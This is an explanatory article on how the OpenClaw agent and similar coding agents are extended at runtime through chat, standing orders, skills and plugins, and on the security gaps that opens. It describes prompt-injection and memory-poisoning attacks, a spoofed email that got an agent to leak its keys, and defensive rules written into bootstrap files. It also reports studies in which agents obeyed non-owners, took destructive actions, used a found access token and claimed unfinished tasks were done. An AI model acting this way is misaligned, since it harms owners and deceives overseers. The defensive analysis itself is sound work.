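# Extending a deployed AI agent at runtime through conversation, standing orders and plugins, and the security risks

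## What does it mean to extend an agent at runtime?

An AI agent is a language model with tools that let it read files, run commands and send messages as well as write text. A program's runtime is the time when it is running, and a runtime extension is anything that adds lasting behaviour to an agent already in use without a new release of its software. A user can extend an agent by telling it something in chat, editing a text file that the agent receives at the start of every session, or installing an extra package.

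The best-documented case is OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent that runs on the user's own computer and answers through WhatsApp, Slack, Telegram and similar apps. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which write and edit software, accept extensions in much the same ways.

### From a message to an action

Suppose a team leader asks her OpenClaw agent on Slack to put together this week's status report and send it to the team. Her message goes first to the Gateway, OpenClaw's central process. The Gateway is the agent's harness, the ordinary software around the model that assembles its input, runs its tool calls and enforces permissions. It first checks the sender. On most chat channels, according to OpenClaw's *Security*, a stranger who messages the agent directly gets a pairing code, and the Gateway doesn't pass the request on.

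The team leader is a known sender, so the harness builds the context, which is all the text the model receives at one step. According to OpenClaw's *Agent loop*, the harness combines a base prompt, a list of available skills, certain files from the agent's workspace and any settings for that run. It also adds the conversation so far. The request is a small part of the total. A sample readout in OpenClaw's *Context* shows 38,412 characters of system instructions, 23,901 of them from workspace files.

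The model then produces either a plain-text reply or a tool call, which is a structured request that names a tool and supplies its arguments, for instance "read the file metrics.csv". The model cannot open the file itself, so the harness checks the arguments against the tool's declared format, opens the file, adds the contents to the context and calls the model again. The cycle, which a tutorial on the programming site freeCodeCamp gives in a few lines of pseudocode, ends only when the model replies in plain text. For the status report, it might run four times, to read the figures, read last week's report, write the new one and post it to the team's channel. The harness also saves the exchange in a transcript.

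None of this changes the model. Its weights, the numbers set during training, stay the same, and anything the agent appears to remember later is stored text that the harness has put back into the context. So without replacing the model, people can add new behaviour only through text that enters the context or code that the harness runs.

### Three ways to teach it the Friday report

The team leader now wants the report every Friday at four, without having to ask for it. The quickest way is to tell the agent, "From now on, send the team a status report every Friday at four." Her message joins the conversation history, and the model will very likely agree to it. That agreement alone won't produce a report on Friday, because the model runs only when something calls it. The instruction can also be lost, because OpenClaw replaces the older part of a conversation with a summary when it grows too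 long, and a new session begins without the old history. An agent with the right tools can save the request to a file or schedule a job for itself, but then the request lasts because of the file or job, not the message.

The second way is to write the file directly. A standing order is a written, lasting instruction that authorises the agent to carry out a defined programme of work without being asked each time, and the maintainers use a weekly status report as their worked example in OpenClaw's *Standing orders*. A short version for this team might read:

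```
Program: Friday status report
Allowed: read project figures, write the report, post it to the team channel
When: Fridays at 16:00
Stop and ask: if a source is missing or a number looks wrong
```

She would put these lines in AGENTS.md, a bootstrap file, which the harness automatically places in the context when a session starts. OpenClaw's *Automations* covers the separate built-in scheduler, which stores a job and wakes the agent at the set time with a prompt such as "do the Friday report". The maintainers recommend using standing orders and the scheduler together, because they consider a standing order with no trigger only a suggestion. They also warn against relying on the agent to remember what someone told it in conversation.

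The third way is to install something. A skill is a folder with an instruction file called SKILL.md, and often scripts beside it:

```
name: status-report
description: Compile and send the weekly status report
Compare this week's figures with last week's, fill in template.md, post it.
```

At first, only a skill's name, description and folder location enter the context. The model reads the rest when a task seems to need it. Anthropic's Claude Code also loads the body of a skill only when the skill is used, unlike the project instructions in CLAUDE.md.

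*SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on skills, formally defines a skill as S = (C, π, T, R). C is a condition that determines whether the skill suits the current situation and goal; π is the policy, which maps what the agent has observed to its next action; T determines when the work is finished; and R is the interface for calling the skill, with its name, inputs and outputs. A tool is a single operation with no decisions inside it, and a plan lasts for only one task. In the Friday skill, π is the line of instructions, while C and T have no exact form. The model infers from a one-line description whether the skill applies, and it judges when the report is done. Even so, on SkillsBench, a benchmark the survey cites, skills curated by people raised agents' pass rates by an average of 16.2 percentage points, though skills that agents wrote for themselves lowered them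 by 1.3 points.

A plugin can add more than a skill can. It is an installable package of tools, skills or other components for the harness, and a native plugin runs its own code inside the harness process. For the Friday report, a plugin could add one tool that fetches the figures, formats them and posts the result. The model would still choose when to call the tool, but the plugin author's code would then carry out all three steps.

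The table compares the paths under OpenClaw's ordinary settings. It lists skills and native plugins separately because skills are mostly text and native plugins are code. The loading details come from OpenClaw's *Agent runtime*, *Skills* and *Plugins*.

| | Chat message | Standing order | Skill | Native plugin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | Text in one conversation | Text in a workspace file | A folder of text, often with scripts | Code in the harness |
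| Who can change it | Any sender the channel admits | Anyone, or any program, able to write to the workspace, including the agent | Anyone able to write to a skill folder or run an install; the agent, for skills it learns | An administrator of the Gateway |
| When it takes effect | On arrival, even in the middle of a task | At the start of the next session | On the agent's next turn | On installation, usually without a restart |
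| How long it lasts | Until a summary drops it or a new session begins | Until someone edits the file | Until someone removes or disables it | Until someone removes or disables it |
| What runs it | The model | The model, when a job or message wakes it | The model, plus any scripts it has the harness run | The Gateway process itself |

The second row includes the agent itself, and this has practical consequences. In *OpenClaw AI Agents*, Bau Lab, a research group at Northeastern University, describes an early version of the system. Agents that needed email installed and configured a mail bridge, then wrote down the set-up so that later sessions would know about it. The lab presents the ease of this as the point of the design: "no compilation step, no schema, no deploy".

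These ways of extending an agent appeared over about three years. OpenAI introduced plugins for ChatGPT in March 2023. Outside companies described their web services in a form the model could read, and the code stayed on the companies' servers. In November 2024 Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting models to tools and data. Its connectors can run on the user's own machine, each as a separate process, as freeCodeCamp's file and calendar connectors do. In 2025 several coding agents, including Codex, adopted AGENTS.md as a common text file for project instructions, and Anthropic introduced skills, in a text format that OpenClaw and other products now also use. OpenClaw had already been renamed twice (Palo Alto Networks, *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis*) when it passed 100,000 stars on GitHub within a week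 in late January 2026. Its users install skills and plugins from ClawHub, a public registry open to outside contributors. A stranger's code, which ran on a remote server in 2023, could now run inside the harness on a user's laptop, and Jiang and colleagues have already described a campaign of nearly 1,200 malicious skills.

### What a software release would have checked

Software companies usually put a change through several safeguards before it reaches users. In code review, a second engineer reads it. Automated tests check that the program produces the expected results. A cryptographic signature lets the user's computer confirm that the file came from the publisher unaltered. In a staged rollout, the publisher sends the new version to a small share of users first, and a rollback restores the old version if something breaks. Even if OpenClaw's developers did all of this for every release,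 someone could still change how the Friday agent behaves on Tuesday afternoon by typing a sentence.

A chat message skips all five safeguards. The pairing code serves partly as a signature because it ties the message to an approved account, but it gives no assurance about the content, since an approved colleague can paste in text from anywhere. Starting a new session is a partial rollback because it clears the conversation, but it does not recall a report already sent to the wrong people or undo a file edit the agent made.

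Standing orders are no better by default. The owner only has to save the file to make a change. Nobody else reviews it, it isn't tested first, and she can restore last week's wording only if she kept a copy. The harness doesn't roll out the change in stages either, though an owner can imitate a staged rollout in the text. In one example in OpenClaw's documentation, an agent that drafts social media posts needs approval for each one during its first 30 days and has standing approval afterwards. This is sensible, but it relies entirely on the model to keep track of the 30 days from the written instructions.

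Skills and plugins retain some of the review and rollback that the text paths lose. ClawHub shows the results of automated security scans on each skill's page, and users can run a separate command to request the skill's verification record from the registry. Neither amounts to code review by someone who knows what the agent can access, so OpenClaw's maintainers tell users to treat third-party skills as untrusted code and read them before enabling them. When an agent changes a skill it wrote for itself, OpenClaw saves the previous version, so the change can be rolled back. But no one reviews the change beforehand, because it is announced only as it takes effect.

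Plugins come closest to ordinary software because they are packages with version numbers. A careful publisher may well have reviewed and tested a plugin, but the person installing it has no guarantee of that, and it is up to her to test it with her agent. OpenClaw's maintainers suggest triggering the new function and checking the result. They also recommend pinning the installation to one chosen version. Without a pin, an install from npm, a large public registry of JavaScript packages, takes the newest compatible stable version. On a single Gateway, a successful install applies to the running system immediately, without a staged rollout.

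Skipping a release process is reasonable when a user wants a report on Friday and the change can only reword it, because the process would be more trouble than the mistakes it caught. But the same file or install command can also change what the agent does with credentials and private mail.

### Why a model cannot tell an order from a quotation

Release safeguards were developed for code, but much of what extends an agent is prose, which is vulnerable to prompt injection. In prompt injection, the model follows text from someone without authority over the agent as if it were a legitimate instruction. OpenClaw's maintainers point out that even an agent that takes messages only from its owner still reads web pages, emails, attachments and pasted logs, any of which can carry hostile instructions. Researchers call injection through such content indirect prompt injection. freeCodeCamp recounts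 a demonstration by Luca Beurer-Kellner of the security company Snyk, in which OpenClaw answered a spoofed email requesting its configuration file by sending the whole file, including access keys. Evidently, nothing outside the model checked whether the sender had any right to the file or stopped the agent from sending it.

The weakness comes from how a model takes in text. The harness gives it one long sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) containing the owner's instructions, the chat and the contents of a web page. Markers show where each part begins, but they are tokens too. Training makes a model more likely to obey text in some positions than in others, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will. A model's context lacks the separation that databases offer, where a program can send a command with blanks in it and supply the values separately, so that a customer's name can never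 turn into a command.

Skills make the boundary even harder to draw. The model fetches the body of SKILL.md through a tool while it works, so instructions it should follow arrive in much the same way as a web page it should only read. A rule against following any instructions that a tool returns would block the attack but also disable the Friday skill. The harness can label outside content as untrusted, as OpenClaw does, but the label is more text for the model to weigh.

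A common defence is to write the rule into a bootstrap file. freeCodeCamp advises readers to tell the agent, in AGENTS.md, never to carry out instructions found in emails or web pages, and it describes the prohibitions in another bootstrap file as hard boundaries that the agent will not cross. The advice is reasonable, but the description overstates what a written rule can do. A rule makes the agent less likely to follow such instructions, but how much less depends on the model. OpenClaw's maintainers report that smaller and older models are markedly easier to manipulate, and they call the choice of model the first and cheapest layer of defence. They want software to enforce limits on any action whose consequences the owner could not accept, for example by restricting the agent's tools, requiring human approval of commands, or using a sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts which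 files and network addresses a program can reach. The maintainers also note that the tools section of AGENTS.md is guidance and doesn't change which tools exist, so if the team leader adds a line there forbidding the agent to send email, the email tool still works.

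## How does a conversation change what an agent does later?

Suppose the team leader types "send me the report every Friday" and her agent agrees. At that point the request exists only in the conversation. Whether a report arrives on Friday depends on where else the agent or the harness saves the request, and on whether something starts the model that day.

### What becomes of the request

At first, the model receives the request every time because the harness resends the conversation with each new message. But a model has a context window, a maximum number of tokens it can take in at once, and OpenClaw shortens a long conversation before it reaches that limit. Under the rules in OpenClaw's *Compaction*, a harness with a one-million-token window starts shortening at 750,000 tokens. It keeps the most recent messages word for word and has a model summarise the rest. The summarising model doesn't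 read all of the rest, because the harness caps its input at 160,000 characters, or about 40,000 tokens, which is roughly a twentieth of a 750,000-token conversation.

When the history exceeds the cap, the harness gives half of the allowance to the newest of the old messages and a quarter to the user's own earlier messages, since those contain the requests, decisions and corrections. That quarter is 40,000 characters, enough for several hundred short messages, so a one-line request has a good chance of reaching the summariser. To stay in the model's context, the request must then be included in the summary and in every later one. If a summary fails the harness's quality checks, OpenClaw uses the best one it has and shows a warning. If the summariser times out, the harness can drop the older messages without a new summary or a notice in the chat. The full transcript stays on disk in every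 case, but it is no longer in the model's context. A new session starts without any of the conversation.

To guard against this loss, OpenClaw runs a hidden turn just before it summarises, reminding the agent to save anything important to memory, which consists of ordinary text files in the agent's workspace. According to OpenClaw's *Memory overview*, these notes go into a file for that day. If the agent writes a note on Monday and the team leader resets the conversation on Friday, the harness loads only the notes for Thursday and Friday. The agent would have to search for Monday's note, and it has little reason to search for a request that is no longer in its context.

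Two other memory files normally load at the start of every session: MEMORY.md for lasting facts and decisions, and USER.md for the user's preferences. The user can add to them by asking the agent directly ("remember that I want the report on Fridays"). Otherwise, material gets there only if a scheduled background process that OpenClaw calls dreaming promotes it from the daily notes. OpenClaw's *Memory architecture* explains that dreaming ranks notes partly by how often the agent has looked them up and on how many days they recurred, so a request made once and never repeated is unlikely to be promoted.

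Explicitly asking the agent to save something is more reliable, provided it actually writes the file. Bau Lab's rule for its own OpenClaw agents is "If it's not in a file, it didn't happen." Panaversity, which publishes an online course on building agents, warns that if the agent answers "Got it" but shows no sign of a file write, it has saved nothing. The course recommends sending the request again, starting with "Save in memory:", and checking that a file write appears. To test whether the agent has kept a preference, the user can open a new session and ask about it.

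A saved note won't make an agent start a report at four o'clock. A request with a set time has to become a scheduled job, which OpenClaw is designed to create as soon as the user makes the request. OpenClaw's maintainers warn against relying on verbal instructions and say that agents most often fail by acknowledging a task without completing it. They cite TriggerBench, a benchmark on which models recalled facts from long contexts almost perfectly but became much worse at remembering to act on an intention.

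Requests that depend on an event work similarly. If the team leader says "when the budget comes up, mention the late invoices", the agent can store the instruction in a small database with its trigger words. Ordinary code then checks each incoming message for those words, without calling the model. By default, such an instruction fires at most three times and expires after 90 days. These limits prevent nagging, but they also stop reminders that the owner meant to be permanent.

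A scheduled job sets when the agent makes the report, but not how. The team leader might correct the method by telling the agent to compare the report with the same week last year, because comparing it with last week isn't useful. OpenClaw now stores such corrections in a learned skill, which the agent writes for itself from its earlier work or conversations.

### How an OpenClaw agent writes its own skills

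Skill Workshop is the OpenClaw component that manages learned skills. According to its guide, *Skill Workshop*, as it stood in late November 2026, OpenClaw keeps learned skills separate from those that people write or install. Each learned skill belongs to one agent and contains a procedure. Facts about the user belong in memory.

The agent can write a learned skill in the middle of a task. If the skill turns out to be wrong, the agent is supposed to correct it in the same turn. It also saves the procedure that succeeded after difficult work that the user is likely to repeat. The user can also type /learn and name the documents or web pages the agent should learn from.

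The agent can also learn without being asked, through a background review. According to OpenClaw's *Self-learning*, the harness counts model iterations, or single calls to the model, across the whole conversation. When the count reaches ten, the harness queues a review, which normally starts once the agent has been idle for 30 seconds. The status report takes about five iterations, so making it twice in one conversation is enough. Scheduled jobs and sessions started by an incoming email don't count. The automatic run on Friday therefore never triggers a review, but the conversation on Monday in which the team leader complains about the result may well trigger one.

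For the review, the harness runs the same model again on a copy of the conversation, with one instruction appended. All the agent's tools remain listed, but only the Skill Workshop tool works. Calls to send a message or run a command come back as unavailable. The review can make at most one change. It should make one only if the next run would otherwise go wrong or repeat work, and only with evidence, such as a correction from the user, a non-obvious method that worked after trial and error, or a faulty step in an existing learned skill. It should ignore guesses, secrets, personal facts, temporary failures and details that apply to a single request. The maintainers expect most reviews to change nothing. These criteria are instructions to a model, so the model decides whether "leave out the refunds" was a lasting rule or applied only once.

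Ordinary code checks the change before it takes effect. It rejects malformed names, files outside the permitted folders and, by default, instruction files over 40,000 bytes. It also rejects the change if a security scanner reports a critical finding, such as a password in plain text. A change that passes applies immediately, and the agent can use the new version from its next turn. The harness saves the old version first and keeps the ten newest for each skill. To reverse a change, the owner can press an Undo button, restore a version from the skill's history, or say "undo" in the conversation.

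The team leader in the example first has to know about the change. OpenClaw shows a notice in its own control panel when a background review changes a skill. Notices in chat channels are off by default, and OpenClaw never sends them to Slack, even if the owner turns them on. She talks to her agent on Slack, so unless she also opens the control panel, she could go weeks without finding out that the agent has rewritten its procedure for her report.

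Learned skills also bypass the allowlist that administrators may be relying on to limit which skills an agent can use. They stay visible to the agent whatever the list contains. To hide one, someone has to archive it or switch off the whole Skill Workshop plugin.

OpenClaw runs two maintenance routines at most once a day. One archives any learned skill that has gone unused for 30 days, and the other shortens a skill that has grown past 12 kilobytes. A second model call then compares the old text with the new, rule by rule, to check that the rewrite hasn't dropped, weakened or added anything. If problems remain after one repair attempt, OpenClaw leaves the skill as it was.

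Owners who want to see a lesson before it applies can switch background learning to "propose" mode. Reviews then save complete drafts, which never load as skills, and the control panel compares each draft for an existing skill with the current text. The owner can also ask the agent to read the drafts and recommend which to keep. That is quicker, but the agent is then the first to judge its own work. OpenClaw doesn't announce new drafts, and once an agent has 50 drafts waiting, further reviews save nothing. The mode applies only to background reviews, so the agent can still write a skill directly when the user asks for one.

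### Approval first, or undo afterwards

Between May and November 2026, Skill Workshop's maintainers changed the default for background learning and what happened to a lesson after the agent drafted it.

| Documentation from | Background learning by default | What happened to a new lesson | Protection against a bad one |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | Off, with the whole feature marked experimental | It waited for approval, unless the owner chose automatic writing | A scanner blocked critical findings |
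| July | Off | It waited for a person to review and apply it | The person's review, plus a scanner |
| September | On | The agent edited its skill files directly | Limits on which files it could edit, but no scan afterwards and no saved version |
| November | On | It applied immediately | A scanner that could refuse it, plus a saved version and undo |

The maintainers were cautious at first. In May, OpenClaw's *Skill workshop plugin* told owners to avoid automatic writing of skills if the agent worked on untrusted input, often handled hostile web pages or email, or shared its skills with a broad team. In June, a post on the project's blog, OpenClaw's *Skill Workshop*, gave the maintainers' fullest case for approval. They argued that a user can ignore one bad answer, but a bad skill can become part of how the agent does future work. A new skill therefore began as a file called PROPOSAL.md,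 which the agent did not use until the user accepted it. The maintainers also saw review as a way to improve drafts, because generated text is often nearly right and needs only a missing step or a safer fallback.

In July OpenClaw's maintainers still promised that self-learning would not "silently change agent behavior". The reviewing model could create or revise one proposal but not apply it. The harness gave the model only the latest turn, and the maintainers had it treat that text as untrusted evidence, not as instructions.

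Some proposals could already take effect without the owner's approval, because an agent working in a conversation could apply them itself. In May the default settings required a person's approval for this, but by July the default was automatic. OpenClaw's *Chat and CLI authoring* confirms in September that the agent could apply a proposal without a further prompt unless the owner changed the setting. The background reviewer could not apply proposals.

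The larger change came with the September edition of OpenClaw's *Self-learning*, which made automatic learning the default and explained why the maintainers considered this safe. They said the reviewer's file tools worked only inside the folder for learned skills, that it kept the permissions of the original conversation, and that it ran separately from the user's work. They also relied on it to read the relevant files in full and check its own changes. Most of these measures limit the damage a bad edit can do elsewhere. Only the last concerns whether the lesson is true, and it depends on the model's judgement. The maintainers admitted that an agent could still make an incorrect edit and told owners to rely on backups, because direct edits left no saved version. For part of the autumn, then, background learning ran without prior approval or a dependable way to undo its edits. By late November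 the maintainers had added the saved versions and the scan.

There is a good argument for letting the agent learn automatically and undoing any mistakes later. Approval takes someone's time, and the agent keeps following the faulty step until the change is approved. An owner with 40 drafts waiting may approve them unread or never open them. Under automatic learning, the correction the team leader made on Monday can be in place by Tuesday. If the agent misunderstood her and puts the columns in the wrong order, she will see the mistake and can reverse it in seconds.

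Undo is much less useful for mistakes that nobody notices. A report that omits the refunds looks like any other report, and restoring the old skill won't recall reports the agent has already sent. It is also unclear whether unreviewed lessons help on average. On SkillsBench, agents did better with skills that people had curated and slightly worse with skills they wrote for themselves. Skill Workshop's narrow criteria may produce better results, but the benchmark gives no reason to skip human review. For an agent that regularly reads strangers' mail, the advice from May still looks right, and OpenClaw's later documentation doesn't rebut it.

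### Who can teach the agent

If an agent learns from conversations, it matters who takes part in them. OpenClaw first checks the sender. Strangers who message the agent directly usually get a pairing code. OpenClaw's maintainers say that in groups, the agent by default takes part only where an allowlist permits it, and usually only when someone mentions it. A few workplace channels trust every member of the workspace by default.

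After that check, the software makes little distinction between people in how they can use tools. According to OpenClaw's *Security trust model*, everyone who can message an agent with tools shares the authority the agent has been given to use those tools. Giving each colleague a separate conversation doesn't change this, because OpenClaw uses session identifiers to route messages, not to decide what anyone may do. The maintainers support one operator per Gateway, or one team whose members trust each other. They tell anyone whose users might attack one another to run separate Gateways.

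So if a colleague in the team channel writes "send the Friday report to the client as well", the agent may do it, and by OpenClaw's rules this isn't a security breach. In describing the threats they plan for, OpenClaw's maintainers note that most failures are of this kind, in which "someone messaged the bot and the bot did what they asked". The team leader probably thinks of the agent as hers and expects it to let a colleague ask for a copy of the report, but not decide who outside the company gets one. The shared authority that the maintainers describe doesn't include that distinction. She would have to write the rule down and hope that the model follows it, or take away the agent's ability to write to clients.

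The best evidence here on agents that obey the wrong person comes from *Agents of Chaos* (2026). Twenty AI researchers spent two weeks interacting with agents in a live laboratory, sometimes as ordinary users and sometimes as attackers. Much like the team leader's agent, these agents had persistent memory, email accounts, file systems, a command line and access to Discord, a group chat service. The researchers documented eleven cases. They saw agents comply with people who were not their owners, disclose sensitive information and take destructive actions on the system. They also found that people could impersonate others to the agents, and that unsafe practices spread from one agent to another. In several cases an agent reported a task as complete when the state of the system showed otherwise, a more serious version of the "Got it" problem.

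In this exploratory study, the researchers selected eleven representative cases and also reported some unsuccessful attempts, so it shows that these failures happen in realistic conditions but not how often. The team leader can't use it to estimate how often her agent would obey a colleague's improper request. The spread between agents may be the most worrying result for her, because an agent can pick up a bad habit from another agent even if its own users never taught it.

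Shared memory lets more people influence an agent. Claude Tag, Anthropic's assistant for team chat, which was in public beta in July 2026, keeps its memory by channel rather than by person. According to Anthropic's *What Claude Tag remembers*, it shares what it learns in public channels across the workspace but keeps a separate store for each private channel. Sharing saves colleagues from explaining the same thing twice, but a mistaken remark in one public channel could affect an answer in another, given to someone who never saw the original conversation.

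People who write web pages and emails don't have to pass any check on senders. Their words reach the agent when an authorised user asks it to read them, as in the indirect prompt injection described earlier.

### How a false lesson outlives its conversation

An agent can learn a false lesson without an attacker. Suppose a colleague tells the agent in the team channel to leave refunds out of the figures for one particular meeting. The agent redoes the report. After the conversation passes ten iterations, the background review misclassifies the request as a correction to the agent's method and adds it to the learned skill for status reports. From then on, the agent leaves out refunds whenever it uses the skill, so the totals are too high every Friday.

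Little in the system is likely to remove that step. Summarising the conversation or starting a new session doesn't affect the skill. The scanner looks for things such as exposed passwords, which a sentence about refunds doesn't contain. The cleanup of unused skills won't catch it, because the agent reads the skill every week and each reading restarts the 30-day count. The routine that shortens long skills is meant to preserve their rules, including the wrong one. The change log records a reason for each edit when one is given, but the reviewing model that misinterpreted the colleague also writes the reason.

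Someone can use the same persistence to plant a lesson, and companies have already tried. Microsoft (2026) reports that businesses hid instructions in "Summarize with AI" buttons on web pages. The link behind such a button carried a prompt that asked the user's AI assistant for a summary and also told it to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first. Microsoft's researchers found more than 50 different prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries, as well as free tools for making them. AI Productivity's *Microsoft Finds 31 Companies Secretly Poisoning AI Chatbot Memories* gives the observation period as 60 days.

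Security researchers call this memory poisoning. An entry that the assistant stores can affect later conversations on unrelated subjects, including health and finance, without the user knowing that anything has changed, according to Help Net Security's *That “summarize with AI” button might be manipulating you*. Microsoft's figures count attempts but don't show how many assistants saved the instruction or how many users then got a skewed recommendation. They do show that ordinary businesses, and not only criminals, think an assistant's memory is worth manipulating. No check distinguished the text that came with the link from the text that the user typed, since both reach the assistant as the user's own prompt.

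OpenClaw protects its memory files by tracking where text came from. The harness labels each stored entry as the owner's, the agent's, untrusted or system text. It keeps the labels in database fields that the model can't change by writing prose, so text from a web page stays untrusted even if it is written as though it came from the owner. Untrusted material includes web pages, tool output and messages from other people in a group chat. Dreaming never promotes untrusted material to MEMORY.md, however often the agent looks it up. When a tool reports that its result came from the network, the harness also treats everything the agent writes in the rest of that turn as untrusted, so the agent can't turn a stranger's claim into a trusted note by paraphrasing it.

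The maintainers acknowledge gaps in this protection. The harness treats a turn this way only if the tool declares that its result came from the network, and a tool that reads local files doesn't do this. If the agent reads a hostile document saved to disk, a note it writes about the document can still be labeled as the agent's own. The restriction also ends with the user's next message. The labels would do little against attacks like the buttons Microsoft found, because that text arrives from the user's own account. In a later discussion of the research, OpenClaw's maintainers concede that their checks on origin don't stop every poisoning attack.

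The checks can also exclude good memories. OpenClaw's *Memory provenance and deletion* explains that the harness keeps one trust record for the whole of MEMORY.md. Suppose the team leader corrects a line in a text editor. The record no longer matches the file, so the next time the agent writes to the file, the harness marks all of it as untrusted and stops loading it automatically. New sessions then start without her preferences. A warning appears in the Gateway's log, where few people will look.

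OpenClaw's documentation doesn't describe the same protection for learned skills. The background review checks who started the turn, but the published criteria for saving a lesson concern its usefulness, and no documented rule keeps untrusted text out of a learned skill. The review also works from a copy of the whole conversation, including any web page or email still in it. This seems inconsistent with the maintainers' reasoning about memory. They chose to track origins because they think scanning text can't reliably catch a poisoned fact. A false procedure is no easier to recognise, yet a scanner is the main content check they describe for learned skills. The documented rules stop the colleague's remark about refunds from passing through dreaming into MEMORY.md, but they don't stop it from ending up in the skill that produces the report.

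Removing a false lesson takes some searching. OpenClaw has a command that deletes the memory entries it can trace to a chosen session and prevents later processes from adding them back. The command works on one agent at a time. It leaves the original transcript in place and misses untracked paraphrases, copies elsewhere and many direct edits to files. The list of what it cleans doesn't include learned skills, so the team leader would have to find the refund step in the status-report skill and restore an earlier version herself. If the harness has saved more than ten versions since the mistake, the last correct one is gone, and she would have to delete the step instead.

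## How do standing orders work, and who can write them?

An agent that learns from conversation can pick up a rule nobody meant to teach it. A standing order avoids this because a person writes the rule down. OpenClaw's maintainers divide each order into four parts. The scope lists what the agent may do, and the triggers set when it acts. Approval gates name the actions that need a person's consent first, and escalation rules tell the agent when to stop and ask for help. A standing order for the Friday report might read:

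```
Program: Friday status report
Scope: read the project figures, write the report, post it in the team channel
Trigger: Fridays at 16:00
Approval gate: ask the team leader before posting if a total moved by over 20%
Escalation: if a source is missing, stop and tell the team leader
Never: send the report outside the company, or change the figures
```

A standing order goes in AGENTS.md, one of the bootstrap files that the harness loads in every session. Another is SOUL.md, which describes the agent's persona and tone. An owner with many programmes can keep them in a separate file called standing-orders.md, but the harness doesn't load that file, so AGENTS.md has to point to it and the model has to open it.

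An instruction can also be cut off if its file is too long. OpenClaw's *Agent workspace* gives default limits of 20,000 characters for an ordinary bootstrap file and 60,000 for all of them together. The harness shortens a file that exceeds the limit and leaves a marker in the text. If the line beginning "Never" is in the missing part, the model won't see it unless it opens the full file. This can easily happen as a file gets older and longer. People rarely delete old instructions, so the files keep growing, according to *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026), a study of the instruction files that coding agents use.

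### One Friday run

The trigger line can't start a run, so the team leader also creates an automation with the prompt "Produce the Friday status report per standing orders." The maintainers advise that the prompt refer to the order instead of copying it, which leaves only one text to update.

At four o'clock the scheduler starts the agent. OpenClaw's *Automation payloads* recommends an isolated run for reports, which starts a fresh session without any earlier conversation. If the team leader sets up the job in chat, she has to choose an isolated run, because by default the job stays attached to the conversation where she created it.

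The harness adds AGENTS.md, the other bootstrap files and the job's prompt to the context. It also tells the model that nobody is present to clarify or approve anything, and that its final reply must be the finished work. The model finds the standing order, reads this week's figures and last week's report, compares the totals and writes the new report as its reply. The scheduler then posts the reply to the Slack channel named in the job.

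Afterwards the team leader can look up what happened. OpenClaw's *Manage automations* explains that the harness records the agent's work and the delivery separately, so a report that the agent finished but Slack rejected counts as a failed run. If the computer was off at four, the Gateway by default runs the missed job when it next starts. The Gateway keeps the history of finished runs for seven days, so an owner who skips one of the weekly log checks the maintainers recommend may find that the record has gone.

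An option called light context can undermine the order without causing an error. It makes a job skip the bootstrap files, so the prompt refers to standing orders that the model hasn't received.

The other is the notice that nobody is present, which conflicts with an order to stop and ask. OpenClaw lets a trusted job's instructions override the notice if they deliberately call for a question, but its documentation doesn't make clear whether a line in AGENTS.md counts. The team leader can avoid this uncertainty by repeating the approval gate in the job's prompt. Even then, the scheduler would post the agent's question where it normally posts the report, where the whole team would see it.

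### Which lines are only requests

An approval gate written in markdown is an instruction to the model. If the model overlooks the line or misjudges the figures, the report goes out anyway. A May 2026 version of OpenClaw's *System prompt* describes safety rules in the prompt as "advisory". A permission that the harness enforces applies to the tool call itself, so the harness can block an email even if the model tries to send it.

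Most of the Friday order consists of requests, though the harness could enforce some of them.

| Line | What the text does | What the harness could do |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Asks the model to keep to three tasks | Restrict the job's tools, and use a sandbox to restrict the files it can read |
| Trigger | Tells the model when the report is due | Start the run, through a scheduled job |
| Approval gate | Asks the model to check the totals and wait | Deliver the report only to the team leader, who forwards it |
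| Escalation | Asks the model to notice a missing source | Alert her if the run fails, but not if the model guesses a figure |
| Never send it outside | Asks the model not to | Withhold the messaging and command tools |
| Never change the figures | Asks the model not to | Withhold the writing and command tools |

Restricting the tools makes the biggest difference. If an owner creates a job without naming any tools, OpenClaw stores an unrestricted policy. If the team leader allowed only the tool for reading files, the agent could not email a client or edit the spreadsheet, whatever the model generated. She would still get her report because the scheduler posts it.

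However, the agent would still have too much read access. The workspace is only the folder where the agent starts, and without a sandbox its tools can open files elsewhere on the computer. The model could copy salaries from another folder into the team channel by mistake.

The approval gate is harder to enforce because the harness can't recognize a total. OpenClaw can enforce approval for commands by sending a person a card and pausing the run until they answer. According to OpenClaw's *Exec approvals*, the harness denies the request by default if the approval interface is unavailable. By contrast, if a model misses a gate written in markdown, it carries on without approval. But the cards apply only to commands, so they don't cover the scheduler's post to Slack. Sending the report to the team leader first would give her a real gate, though it would add a minute's work every Friday.

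Even with an enforced gate, if she answers a card with "Always allow", later runs of the job can use that permission without her approving it again.

### How often agents follow written rules

The value of a written request depends on how often agents follow it. Most of the evidence comes from coding agents, which also load files such as AGENTS.md automatically. In *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026) compared 621 versions of these files with 6,541 changes that agents made in 268 software projects. Where possible, they turned instructions into scripts that checked whether a change complied.

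Agents followed the instructions more often than not, but they followed some consistently and others practically never. Compliance differed between agents and between kinds of instruction, so an owner learns more from testing her own rule than from any average. The scripts could check only instructions that leave traces in a project's files, so the study provides little evidence about a rule like "ask before posting".

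*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) came closer to testing that kind of rule. Dhuri gave three coding agents small projects that contained a temptation, such as a forbidden route to a service or an administrator's function that could do damage. The agents worked with a one-page rules file, a neutral file of similar length or no file, and their usual permission prompts were off. In most of the tests with a rules file or no file, a gate between the agent and the service blocked forbidden requests. The gate was an ordinary filter with no model involved.

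The agents tried to cross a boundary in 5 of the 90 runs behind the gate, three times without the rules file and twice with it. The gate blocked every attempt. Because of a mistake in Dhuri's script, the agents never faced those boundaries with the rules file but no gate, so the experiment can't show whether the written rules alone would have been enough.

In all five runs of one test without the rules file, OpenCode, a coding agent unrelated to the Friday example, used an access token it had found. With the file, no token reached the service, though the gate had to stop one attempt. But agents asked a person before a destructive action less often with the file (8 of 15 runs) than without it (11 of 15). Dhuri ran each combination once and was the only person to score the results, so both differences are tentative.

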